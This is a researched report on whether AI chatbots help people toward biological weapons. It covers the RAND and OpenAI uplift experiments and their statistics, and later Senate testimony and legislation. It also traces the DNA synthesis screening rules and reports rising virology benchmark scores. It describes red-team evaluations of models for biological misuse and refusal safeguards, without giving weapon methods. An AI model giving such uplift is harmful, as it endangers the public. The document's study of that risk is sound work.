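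The experts' results are also closer to his forecast because the experts had a model without refusals. Their gain was the largest in the study. This is one reason not to treat the RAND result, which came from models that often refused, as conclusive even for the AI of 2023.

OpenAI's researchers also found more dangerous material online than they had expected, including step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice that could be found with a quick search. They thought attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise than by a lack of information. This was similar to what Murdick had told the Senate. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the finding, but it had also just reported a possible uplift from its own product.

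### The dispute over the significance test

OpenAI reported that the difference was not statistically significant. According to a footnote in its report, it would have been significant if the researchers had looked only at total accuracy and had not adjusted for making many comparisons.

OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction because it had run a separate test for each task, measure and group. Five tasks, five measures and two groups make fifty comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, fifty tests of a chatbot that gave no help would produce two or three apparent successes by chance. The correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so for fifty tests the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent.

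The argument for the Bonferroni correction is that researchers who can choose among fifty results after seeing them can nearly always find one that looks significant. OpenAI did not report that it had chosen total accuracy as its main measure in advance. But total accuracy was an obvious choice because it summarizes whether people got the answers right. The correction is also stricter than necessary when measures overlap, and accurate answers will often be complete too.

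OpenAI wanted a "tripwire" that would warn it when a model became dangerous, and pointed out that standard statistics mainly protect against false alarms. For a tripwire, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI based its headline finding on the strict test but argued in the same document that people should not rely on such tests alone. The results are best read as moderate evidence that the unrestricted GPT-4 helped experts write somewhat better answers, and much weaker evidence that it helped the students.

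A significance test cannot show whether a gain of 0.88 points matters. A point on the scale does not represent a fixed amount of progress, because a participant who missed a basic step got no marks for the more advanced steps that depended on it. OpenAI therefore also counted answers that scored at least 8, the level it had chosen as a sign of greater concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that level on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

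### Why a small study can miss a real effect

The experts' gain in accuracy shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that experts' average scores typically differ from one another by 1.5 points. This standard deviation is an assumption for illustration, not a figure from OpenAI. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.42 points.

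The observed gain of 0.88 is then about 2.1 standard errors. On a one-sided test, which OpenAI used, it would be significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level, the threshold after correcting for five comparisons. This is consistent with OpenAI's footnote.

If GPT-4 really does raise experts' scores by 0.88 points, the measured gain would still vary each time the experiment was repeated, because chance affects who takes part. The next table shows how often the experiment would detect the gain, and how many participants it would need to detect it four times out of five.

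| Threshold | Chance of detecting the gain with 25 per group | People needed per group for an 80 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (a single test) | about 65 per cent | about 37 |
| 1 per cent (corrected for five tests) | about 38 per cent | about 60 |
| 0.1 per cent (corrected for fifty tests) | about 13 per cent | about 92 |

Under the strictest threshold, the experiment would miss a real gain of this size about seven times out of eight. If the true gain for students was smaller, at 0.25 points, and their scores varied as much, even a single uncorrected test would detect it only about one time in seven, and a reliable study would need roughly 450 students in each group.

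Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a society worried about terrorism cares most about the few people who succeed completely. If AI raised the success rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance of seeing no successes in a group of 25 people would be 60 per cent without AI and 36 per cent with it. An experiment of OpenAI's size would give researchers almost no information about such a change.

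OpenAI avoided the obvious remedy, a larger study, partly because of cost and partly because every participant learned something about making biological threats. Other companies would also be training their own participants in the same way. OpenAI ran criminal background checks and required everyone to keep the material secret, but it still tried to expose as few people to it as possible.

### Where the citations led

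In November 2023, while RAND was still analysing its plans, 1a3orn published an essay on how policy papers used the existing research. 1a3orn argued that evidence that LLMs are dangerous should show both that they provide information people could not easily get elsewhere and that a lack of this information is what prevents attacks. 1a3orn then followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI on when developers should withhold powerful models.

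None of the trails led to a controlled experiment. Some led to general discussions of what LLMs might do, and several led to the classroom exercise at MIT. Others led to Anthropic's statements about its unpublished study, which 1a3orn considered the best of the evidence but impossible for outsiders to assess.

The policy paper also cited Sandbrink (2023), *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, to support the idea that AI could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to obtain. But Sandbrink had left open whether then-current LLMs taught such subjects better than a search engine. He argued plausibly that they might, because an LLM can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and mention things the beginner did not know to ask about. According to one hypothesis he cited, Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist failed partly because he misunderstood a basic fact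 about the organism he was working with. If so, a good tutor might have made the group more dangerous, but the hypothesis is unproven and concerns a single case.

1a3orn's tracing is persuasive, and it applies to legislatures too. Bengio's testimony and the Lords report both cited the same study, which had about a dozen students and no control group, so finding the claim in both is not independent confirmation.

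The essay's suspicions about motive are weaker. 1a3orn pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about risks from AI, had funded many of the organisations involved, and suggested that it might have wanted research to support a ban on open models. One commenter under *Propaganda or Science* replied that the foundation had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote the paper 1a3orn cited on the other side. Another, who worked for an organisation the foundation funded, could recall only one project it had specifically requested. Shared funding is a fair reason to examine the methods closely, but the lack of control groups would be just as serious if someone else had funded the research.

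Commenters also objected that 1a3orn had blurred the difference between present and future models. The policy paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to this, but replied that the paper made factual claims about an indefinite future while recommending policies that would start soon.

One of Gopal's co-authors joined the discussion and conceded that a control group using Google would have made the study much more rigorous. The team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also conceded that the results therefore did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the danger from non-experts, but still defended the conclusion about future models, arguing that LLMs are useful less as stores of facts than as cheap expert tutors. The co-author argued that anyone who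 expected LLMs to speed up medical research should expect them to help with weapons as well, because the skills overlap.

1a3orn replied that, because of this overlap, the proposed restrictions on open models would achieve little. If the valuable help consists of ordinary biology lessons, an attacker can get it by asking a well-protected chatbot innocent questions. That is a good objection to relying on refusals, but it does not show that the tutoring would be harmless. It may also strengthen the case for controls such as gene synthesis screening, which work however the attacker learned the biology.

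A researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with which several of the authors were affiliated, said that people in the field may have reasons for concern that would be dangerous to publish, and admitted that this secrecy makes their errors hard to catch. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must reason with exceptional care and should pay trusted opponents to check the work. No such check of Anthropic's study had been available to senators.

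### The review of December 2024

Critics had already pointed to missing control groups, and by the end of 2024 they could also cite a review of the published research by Peppin and colleagues. It concluded that current LLMs and biological design tools did not pose an immediate risk. The reviewers worked at universities, research institutes and AI companies, including the LLM developers Cohere and Mistral AI, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

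For LLMs, Peppin and colleagues compared the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and a brief report by Anthropic of "minor uplift" from its model Claude 3. Anthropic had not fully reported its methods or whether the result was statistically significant. Gryphon Scientific had taken part in the RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic studies, so they were less independent of one another than they looked. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that all of the studies left out much of what an attack involves. Some estimates put the number of people with the necessary skills and access to materials at only 30,000 worldwide.

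Almost no experiments tested the misuse of biological design tools. Peppin and colleagues argued instead from the tools' known weaknesses. Even AlphaFold's predictions had proved hard to use in drug design, training data were scarce and expensive, and only trained people with good laboratories could do much with the output. They inferred that the danger came mainly from states and other sophisticated users. Matheny had identified roughly the same source of danger, although he found it more alarming.

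The review rightly criticizes weak methods, but it sometimes treats a failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none. According to its table of studies, every comparison with the internet found a non-significant increase in risk, but RAND had measured a slight decrease, and the significance of Anthropic's increase was unknown. More importantly, the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect, so they cannot establish that LLMs do "not meaningfully increase" the danger, though they can fairly be said to leave the claims of 2023 unproven.

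Peppin and colleagues warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk because of their findings. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps in an attack, examine models built for biology more closely, and run better-controlled experiments before governments made such tests compulsory. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that September had also complained that headlines exaggerated what current AI enabled malicious people to do.

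### Old models and paper plans

None of these criticisms refutes Amodei's prediction, because he had agreed that the AI of 2023 was unreliable. DailyAI quoted Mouton making the same point about his own study, that LLMs had not yet closed the knowledge gap but might in future. RAND had tested whether the models of summer 2023 helped, but had not measured how far they were from helping.

That distance could have been short. Mouton and colleagues referred to research on consultants, probably the study Romney had mentioned at the September hearing. Consultants with an LLM did over 40 per cent better than those without one on tasks within the LLM's abilities, but were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond its abilities. If the same is true of attack planning, an LLM could go from a hindrance to a considerable help as it improves, and a slightly negative result for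 one generation would be weak evidence about the next.

There were signs that assessments were changing before the December 2024 review came out. In that review, Peppin and colleagues quoted OpenAI's finding that o1, a newer model, could help experts with operational planning for reproducing a known biological threat. OpenAI still judged that it could not replace the hands-on skills a non-expert would lack. At RAND itself, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Later trials tested such claims more directly.

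The RAND and OpenAI studies were also limited because participants produced only written work, so neither study measured success in the laboratory. An LLM that adds little to a written plan may still help someone work out why an experiment has failed. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory were assessing, from July 2024, how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helped people with standard laboratory tasks such as keeping cells alive.

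## Later Senate testimony and what lawmakers did with it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October 2023, about three months before RAND and OpenAI published their controlled comparisons of people with and without a chatbot. The order required developers of the largest models to report to the government, and it would require federally funded scientists to buy custom DNA from suppliers that screened orders. Senators also proposed several bills and frameworks in 2023 and 2024, but Congress enacted none of them. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The DNA rule outlasted it, and the White House issued a stricter version in November 2026.

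### Inglesby's two pandemic risks

Tom Inglesby, a physician who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, testified to a Senate health subcommittee on 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed the order. The hearing was about AI in health care, and the other three witnesses talked mainly about insurance denials, patient data and doctors' paperwork. But the transcript, the Senate HELP Committee's *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2024), shows that both leaders of the subcommittee were already thinking about biological threats. Ed Markey, the Democratic chairman, said unregulated experiments with AI "may fuel our next pandemic". Roger Marshall, the senior Republican, called bioterrorism his biggest concern about AI but also warned against rules that would destroy innovation.

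In his written statement, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, Inglesby asked Congress to focus on two dangers. AI might make it quicker or easier to bring back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. It might also help someone create a new biological agent that could start a pandemic. He thought both LLMs and biological design tools could contribute to these dangers, "now or in the foreseeable future".

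Inglesby told Senator Tina Smith that his greatest worry was something that would spread beyond anyone's control. This was a narrower concern than biological weapons in general. It excludes anthrax, the weapon in Harris's story about Llama 2, because anthrax does not spread from person to person. The two dangers also call for different defences, since checks on DNA orders catch known viruses better than new designs.

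Inglesby gave no date, and he did not argue, as Amodei had, that a few missing pieces of knowledge were holding non-experts back. He wrote that more study was clearly needed, but that preliminary evidence pointed to a danger in the foreseeable future. Research teams outside government had briefed him on early technical studies, which he found "quite worrying", but he did not name the teams or describe what they had done. Inglesby was better qualified to judge such work than most of the people Anthropic had briefed, and he had no AI product to sell, but the public was again hearing an expert's reaction to studies it could not read.

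Inglesby cited a Reuters report on the July hearing, where Amodei testified, as evidence that leaders in AI ranked biological risk among their highest concerns. He cited it again, with a post by Anthropic about its own red teaming, to show that developers were making progress in understanding the risk. Both citations are fair, since they concern what companies believed and did. But Inglesby's testimony isn't wholly separate support for Amodei's, because it relies on some of the same material.

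He made three requests:

- Congress should empower the Department of Health and Human Services to make every American buyer of synthetic DNA or RNA use a supplier that screens both orders and customers. Biden's order covered only buyers with federal funding, and Inglesby understood that the executive branch had no authority to go further.
- Congress should commission a rapid report on whether the order would deal adequately with the worst biological risks. The order already required studies from the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, but nobody had to send them to Congress or propose new laws in them.
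- Developers should have to red-team any model with serious potential for biological misuse. A federal agency should audit the models and tell Congress what powers it would need if one failed, such as the power to pause or stop development.

The third request addressed a weakness in the order, which required companies to report the results of their red teaming but did not require them to do any. The reporting duty also applied only to companies. Inglesby wanted it to depend on what a model could do, whoever had built it. Like Amodei, he worried that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so he thought testing was most urgent before then.

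Senator John Hickenlooper asked how large the risk would be without federal rules on gene synthesis. Inglesby explained how someone might exploit the lack of rules but did not estimate the risk. He added that the industry wanted regulation because careful companies were paying for checks that their competitors skipped. Hassan, who had repeated Harris's story at her own hearing seven weeks earlier, used her turn to ask Inglesby about antimicrobial resistance.

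### Saunders and OpenAI's o1

William Saunders, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that OpenAI's o1 was the first model to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 five days earlier.

Saunders's claim matches the system card for o1, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, on a scale from "low" to "critical". It had rated GPT-4o, an earlier model, "low". However, Saunders left out two qualifications in the card. OpenAI considered the risk limited because the experts o1 could help already know a great deal. It also found that o1 did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat, because the model could not replace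 hands-on laboratory skill.

The omission matters because Amodei had warned the same subcommittee in 2023 about people without specialist training. A senator could easily have taken Saunders to mean that this danger was starting to arrive, when the finding was about help for experts. OpenAI would have rated a model "high" if it enabled someone with only basic training in biology to create a threat, and its policy barred the release of any model still rated "high" after safeguards. In September 2024, 14 months after Amodei's forecast, OpenAI was therefore reporting a model one capability threshold short of what he had described. The tests behind the rating used written questions and experts' judgements of written answers, so they had much the same limits as the studies that RAND and OpenAI had published in January.

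Whether o1 was the "first" is also debatable. Anthropic had already reported a minor uplift from Claude 3, though with few details, and OpenAI's own experiment with GPT-4 had found a possible uplift. With o1, a leading developer announced for the first time that a model had crossed a threshold the developer had set in advance.

Saunders was more concerned with the quality of the testing. He said that OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour and might miss dangerous abilities in later models. A system card cannot settle whether he was right, because the company writes it. Saunders had seen OpenAI's practices from the inside, but he left in February 2024, months before the o1 release, so for that model he had only the same public document as everyone else.

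### What Congress drafted

Some members of Congress were worried about AI and biology before any of this testimony. Inglesby's footnotes include an October 2022 press release, issued before ChatGPT existed, in which Anna Eshoo, a Democratic representative from California, urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI. Markey and Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, announced two bills on AI and biological threats on 18 July 2023, a week before Amodei testified, so his forecast cannot have prompted them.

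| Measure | Sponsors | Biological provision | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (July 2023) | Markey, Budd | Health department to assess whether AI could help people develop pathogens or weapons | Not enacted |
| Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act (July 2023) | Budd, Markey | Health department to plan for such threats | Not enacted |
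| Securing Gene Synthesis Act (2023) | Markey, Eshoo | Federal rules on gene synthesis | Not enacted |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act (2023) | Hickenlooper, Budd | Federal oversight of the gene synthesis industry | Not enacted |
| Framework for a US AI Act (September 2023) | Blumenthal, Hawley | None by name; licences for advanced general models | Did not become law |
| Framework on extreme AI risks (April 2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Licences for the largest models, to prevent biological and other mass-casualty misuse | Led to a bill in December 2024 |
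| Senate AI roadmap (May 2024) | Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich, Young | Money and recommendations for defence against AI-assisted weapons | Advice to committees, with no legal force |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | A federal office to review the largest models | Lapsed in January 2025 |

The Markey–Budd bills were the most cautious of these measures and, given the evidence in 2023, arguably the best founded. A law that orders an assessment can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. Markey told the November hearing that his legislation would have the health department identify and respond to biosecurity threats involving AI. Inglesby supported the risk assessment bill and suggested that the assessment focus on whatever Biden's order had left undone.

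Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the July 2023 hearing, published their framework six weeks later. It would have required developers of sophisticated general models to register with an independent body and test their models before release, which resembled what Amodei had asked for. But the one-page text did not mention biological weapons. The senators also wanted to make companies liable for harm, protect children and restrict exports to China, so Amodei's warning was at most one of several reasons for the licensing proposal. In September 2025 they introduced a bill under which the Department of Energy would evaluate advanced AI systems.

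Mitt Romney did more than any other senator to turn the biological warning into a proposed law. In September 2023 he doubted that senators could draft a detailed bill, but seven months later he and three colleagues proposed federal oversight of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The oversight would address only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. They left open whether an existing department, a coordinating body or a new agency should be in charge. Hassan joined them as a fifth sponsor of the resulting bill, which would have put a new office within the Department of Commerce in charge. They introduced it on 19 December 2024, two weeks before the Congress ended and Romney retired.

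The four senators who ran the Insight Forums took a softer position in their roadmap. According to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, forum participants had proposed several ways of deciding which models to regulate, including by the amount of computing used. The group encouraged committees to consider rules based on what models can do instead. Capabilities are a more direct measure of danger, but the tests for them were still immature, and the senators accepted that committees might need "proxy metrics" in the meantime. Computing power is one such proxy, and a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

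On biology, the roadmap says only that AI "has the potential to increase the risk posed by bioweapons". The senators cited no experiments, although Casagrande, who had run controlled ones, had taken part in the eighth forum. They referred committees to two national commissions, one on biotechnology and one on AI, and to ways of keeping adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-assisted weapons programme. This concern matched Matheny's fear of governments rather than Amodei's fear of lone novices. The senators also wanted emergency funding to advance the use of AI in chemical and biological synthesis and to develop safeguards against dangerous products of that synthesis. They did not specify amounts for biosecurity, but set a target of at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI innovation.

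### Alstott's list and Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 came closer than any bill to doing what a witness had asked for. Alstott gave the Senate six recommendations six weeks before Biden signed the order, and most of them have a counterpart in it.

| Alstott, September 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters with, for example, more than 10,000 advanced chips | Report clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | Ended with the order |
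| Protect models above 10²⁶ operations against theft | Report what protection such models have | Ended with the order |
| Have outsiders assess these models and hold back unsafe ones | Report red-team results; no duty to test or hold back | Ended with the order |
| Safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent | None |
| Identity checks on customers and mandatory gene synthesis screening | Both, for purchases by federally funded researchers | Stricter rule for the same buyers; bills to cover everyone |

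Biden's order was weaker than Alstott's proposals in most respects, because it mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing. It also set a higher threshold for computing clusters. An advanced AI chip in 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster of 10,000 could perform about 10¹⁹, a tenth of that threshold.

The order's two main thresholds fit together. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁶ in

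10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about 12 days at its theoretical maximum. Real training runs often achieve less than half of that speed, so it would take about a month. The government would therefore learn of any single cluster that could quickly train a model above the reporting limit.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the limit was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. A hundred advanced chips, which a well-funded university laboratory might have, could reach that in the same 12 days. Alstott's list had no separate figure for biology. The lower limit brought biological design tools within the order's scope, so it addressed the dangers described by Matheny and Inglesby better than those described by Amodei. But, like Amodei's growth rates, it measured what went into a model, not what the model could do, so a small model trained on unusually dangerous data could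 stay below it.

The order also reflects Amodei's concern in its definition of the models that companies had to report, which included those that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological weapons. The government wrote novice uplift into an official definition before anyone had published a controlled experiment on it. Acting early imposed little practical burden, since the threshold, like Alstott's, was above every existing general model.

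The order also asked the Department of Commerce to examine open-weight models. The administration had taken biological risk seriously enough to require reporting, but in July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting open-weight models for now, which was the most contentious remedy. It found that the evidence did not justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead.

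### The rule on DNA that survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended the requirement to report large models and computing clusters. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required regular reports, but had not finalized it.

The DNA rule outlasted the order because the White House science office had issued it separately. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness office, dates it to 29 April 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that met the framework's conditions. According to a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, the main conditions were that suppliers attest to screening customers and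 sequences, reporting suspicious orders and keeping records. On 5 May 2025, Trump issued his own order on biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers once the policy is in full force in October 2027. Suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and the institute will also test the suppliers, who could previously vouch for themselves. DNA-making machines inside laboratories may run only jobs that a verified system has approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up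 to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy still exempts companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money, a gap Inglesby pointed out in 2023, and an attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Many suppliers may well screen every order once they have a verified system, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also notes that a future administration can revise the policy and that the institute's work depends on funding. Science reported "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", in a summary listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

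Two bills before Congress in 2026 would go further. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Senate bill in January. According to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), it directs the Department of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen all orders and customers, and requires a review of the government's biosecurity powers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* names Amy Klobuchar, who had attended Amodei's testimony, as Cotton's Democratic partner. It adds that suppliers would face audits and adversarial tests, and mentions a separate bipartisan bill on technical standards. Members of the House introduced the House bill on 31 August 2026, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it in the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative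 wants sponsors to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, since bills not passed by the start of January 2027 will lapse.

A separate policy, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It calls for monitoring dangers from AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The policy governs biological research and does not restore the reporting duties for AI developers.

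The proposals on Alstott's list that survived did not depend on his being right about chatbots. Murdick had disagreed with him about the danger from AI but wanted the same screening. This broad support probably helped the screening rule survive a change of president, whereas rules for AI companies divided the parties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum behind screening to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents.

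Efforts to introduce nucleic acid screening predate the AI testimony. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces them to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised a virus, showing that the technology could be misused. Within a few years, private organisations were developing screening software. The 2023 witnesses gave lawmakers another reason to adopt an existing proposal, and Biden's order made it a condition of funding.

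Amodei's position seems to have broadened too. In July 2023 he asked the Senate only for controls on AI. In June 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a law on DNA screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter. Life scientists, former White House officials and the leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

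### The charge against RAND and its funders

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's order, especially the reporting requirements for powerful models. Its sources were an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to catastrophic risks. In October, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies.

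The charge was that a single donor with strong views about catastrophic risk was paying for the research, the experts who presented it and some of the staff who advised lawmakers on it. Such a network could draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination, even if no one acted dishonestly. Besides funding RAND, Open Philanthropy had given large grants to Inglesby's centre since 2017.

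RAND replied that funders do not influence its results or recommendations and that strict policies protect its objectivity. Matheny said at the recorded meeting that officials in several parts of government were already worried about catastrophic risk and had asked RAND for analysis. The organisation that ran the fellowships said its donors did not choose where fellows worked or what they worked on.

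Alstott's list resembles the order, which supports Politico's account of RAND's role. The resemblance is much weaker evidence of improper influence, since governments routinely ask think tanks for help and Alstott had published his proposals under his own name. RAND's later conduct also counts against the idea that its donor had bought a conclusion. RAND published its January 2024 experiment and overstated how reassuring the result was, and an organisation that wanted only to raise alarm would be very unlikely to do either.

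A more serious problem was that senators could mistake related sources for independent ones. Amodei and Alstott had both cited Matheny, who was Alstott's employer. In September 2023, Anthropic announced that Matheny was also a member of the trust that chooses some of the company's directors. He left the trust in December to avoid conflicts of interest over policy. These ties don't make any of the three men wrong, and specialists in a small field often know one another. But a committee that heard the same warning from Anthropic, RAND and Johns Hopkins had less independent confirmation than the number of institutions suggested.

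Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties raised a related objection in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology on 14 December 2023. They had learned that the agency planned to fund research through its new AI Safety Institute, with RAND as a likely recipient, and complained that it had not explained how it would choose recipients. They also thought that much AI safety research was self-referential and had not benefited from criticism by outside experts, so the institute should hold it to the same scientific standards as other work.

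That criticism was largely justified for biological weapons at the time, as 1a3orn had shown the month before by tracing citations. The best reply is that the institute was meant to supply the missing rigour by developing tests that outsiders could repeat. Cutting off the people who had worked on the problem would have left the institute with few researchers to call on. An open competition with outside reviewers would have met the committee's objection without excluding RAND.

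### Who gains from the rules

Other critics questioned the developers' motives. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI under the control of a few companies. Andrew Ng, who later took part in the eighth Insight Forum, argued that some large companies were stoking fear of AI because they did not want to compete with open models. Both men were talking mainly about human extinction, but their argument also applies to claims about biological weapons.

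The argument that regulation would favour some companies over others is strongest for open-weight models. If regulators could order the recall of any model that gave dangerous advice, as Russell had proposed, Anthropic could comply by changing a model on its own computers, but Meta could not retrieve Llama 2 from everyone who had downloaded it. A rule that looks neutral would therefore burden companies that release their models' weights much more. Licences can also favour large companies because much of their cost is fixed. For example, a hypothetical $5 million for testing would add 0.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost of a $5 million one.

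The measures that officials drafted fit less well with the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to burden their rivals. Biden's order and Romney's framework applied to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only the richest developers could hope to build. Small companies and every existing open model were exempt, and the order's main duties would fall first on Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. The lower threshold for biological models could have affected universities and start-ups, but it only required them to report.

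Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's accusation and said it was important to start discussing the risks before more powerful systems arrived. Amodei had accepted that his proposals might slow his own company. Neither statement rules out self-interest, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that burdens it least. LeCun's employer also had an interest, since it released open models and would have been burdened by restrictions.

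People on both sides of the debate had interests at stake, which is a reason to demand better evidence from everyone but is of little use in judging whether chatbots help attackers. Inglesby was a partial exception among the witnesses because he had no models to sell. His centre's donor had views on AI risk, but the Center for Health Security had been working on epidemics and biological threats for 25 years, since long before LLMs.

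DNA screening raises the same suspicion in a milder form. Established suppliers already pay for checks, and a law would impose that cost on competitors who do not. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, among the challenges for screening policy. AI developers would gain a safeguard that others pay for. Yet the suppliers' complaint about unfair competition is also the best argument for a law, because without one, careful companies lose business and a dangerous customer can look for a supplier that does not screen.

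## Evidence on AI and biological weapons when the predicted date came

The period covered by Amodei's prediction began on 25 July 2025. An experiment at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was then in its fifth week, with 153 beginners attempting a harmless version of the work needed to make a virus. Half used the leading chatbots and half had only the internet. By then AI models were outscoring virologists on written tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI had each decided that a new model needed stronger safeguards against biological misuse. But the beginners with chatbots completed the main laboratory sequence no more often than the others. Four months after the prediction period ended, no public official report appears to attribute a biological attack to help from AI.

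Specialists were still describing the danger as a forecast when the predicted period began in July 2025. They wrote in a Nuclear Threat Initiative statement that month, *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, that advances in AI were "likely to lower barriers" for people who want to cause harm with biology.

### What the models know

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. Its questions are about practical work, especially troubleshooting experiments, and many include images. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material but covers methods that both hospital laboratories and weapons programmes could use. It addressed a gap in the evidence from 2023, when nobody could say how much tacit knowledge an LLM had absorbed.

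Specialists answered only 21.1 per cent of the test's text-only questions correctly, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection's report on its own model. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) gave eight biology tests to 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each test ten times. On the text-only virology questions, the top score rose more than fourfold over the period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. Together, the two sources imply that the top score rose from about 10 per cent to a little over 40 per cent. Amodei had not given the Senate a comparison of this kind between generations of models.

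Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full set of questions, including those with images. The model scored 52.0 per cent, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every specialist who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had beaten all the specialists.

The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. Specialists often answer only some of the questions, so some individual scores depend on very few answers. On another of SecureBio's tests, the one person who matched or beat GPT-5.5 had answered only two questions. The scoring is also strict. Multiple-response questions give no credit unless every correct option is selected, so a score of 21 per cent doesn't mean that virologists get four-fifths of their work wrong.

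A more basic objection is that the test measures a model and not the person using it. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, so a high score shows how well a model answers someone who knows what to ask. It may answer a beginner much less well. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio staff members Mueller and Donoughe (2026) called it "an open question" how performance on such tests translates into real-world risk, and made answering it a priority for the year.

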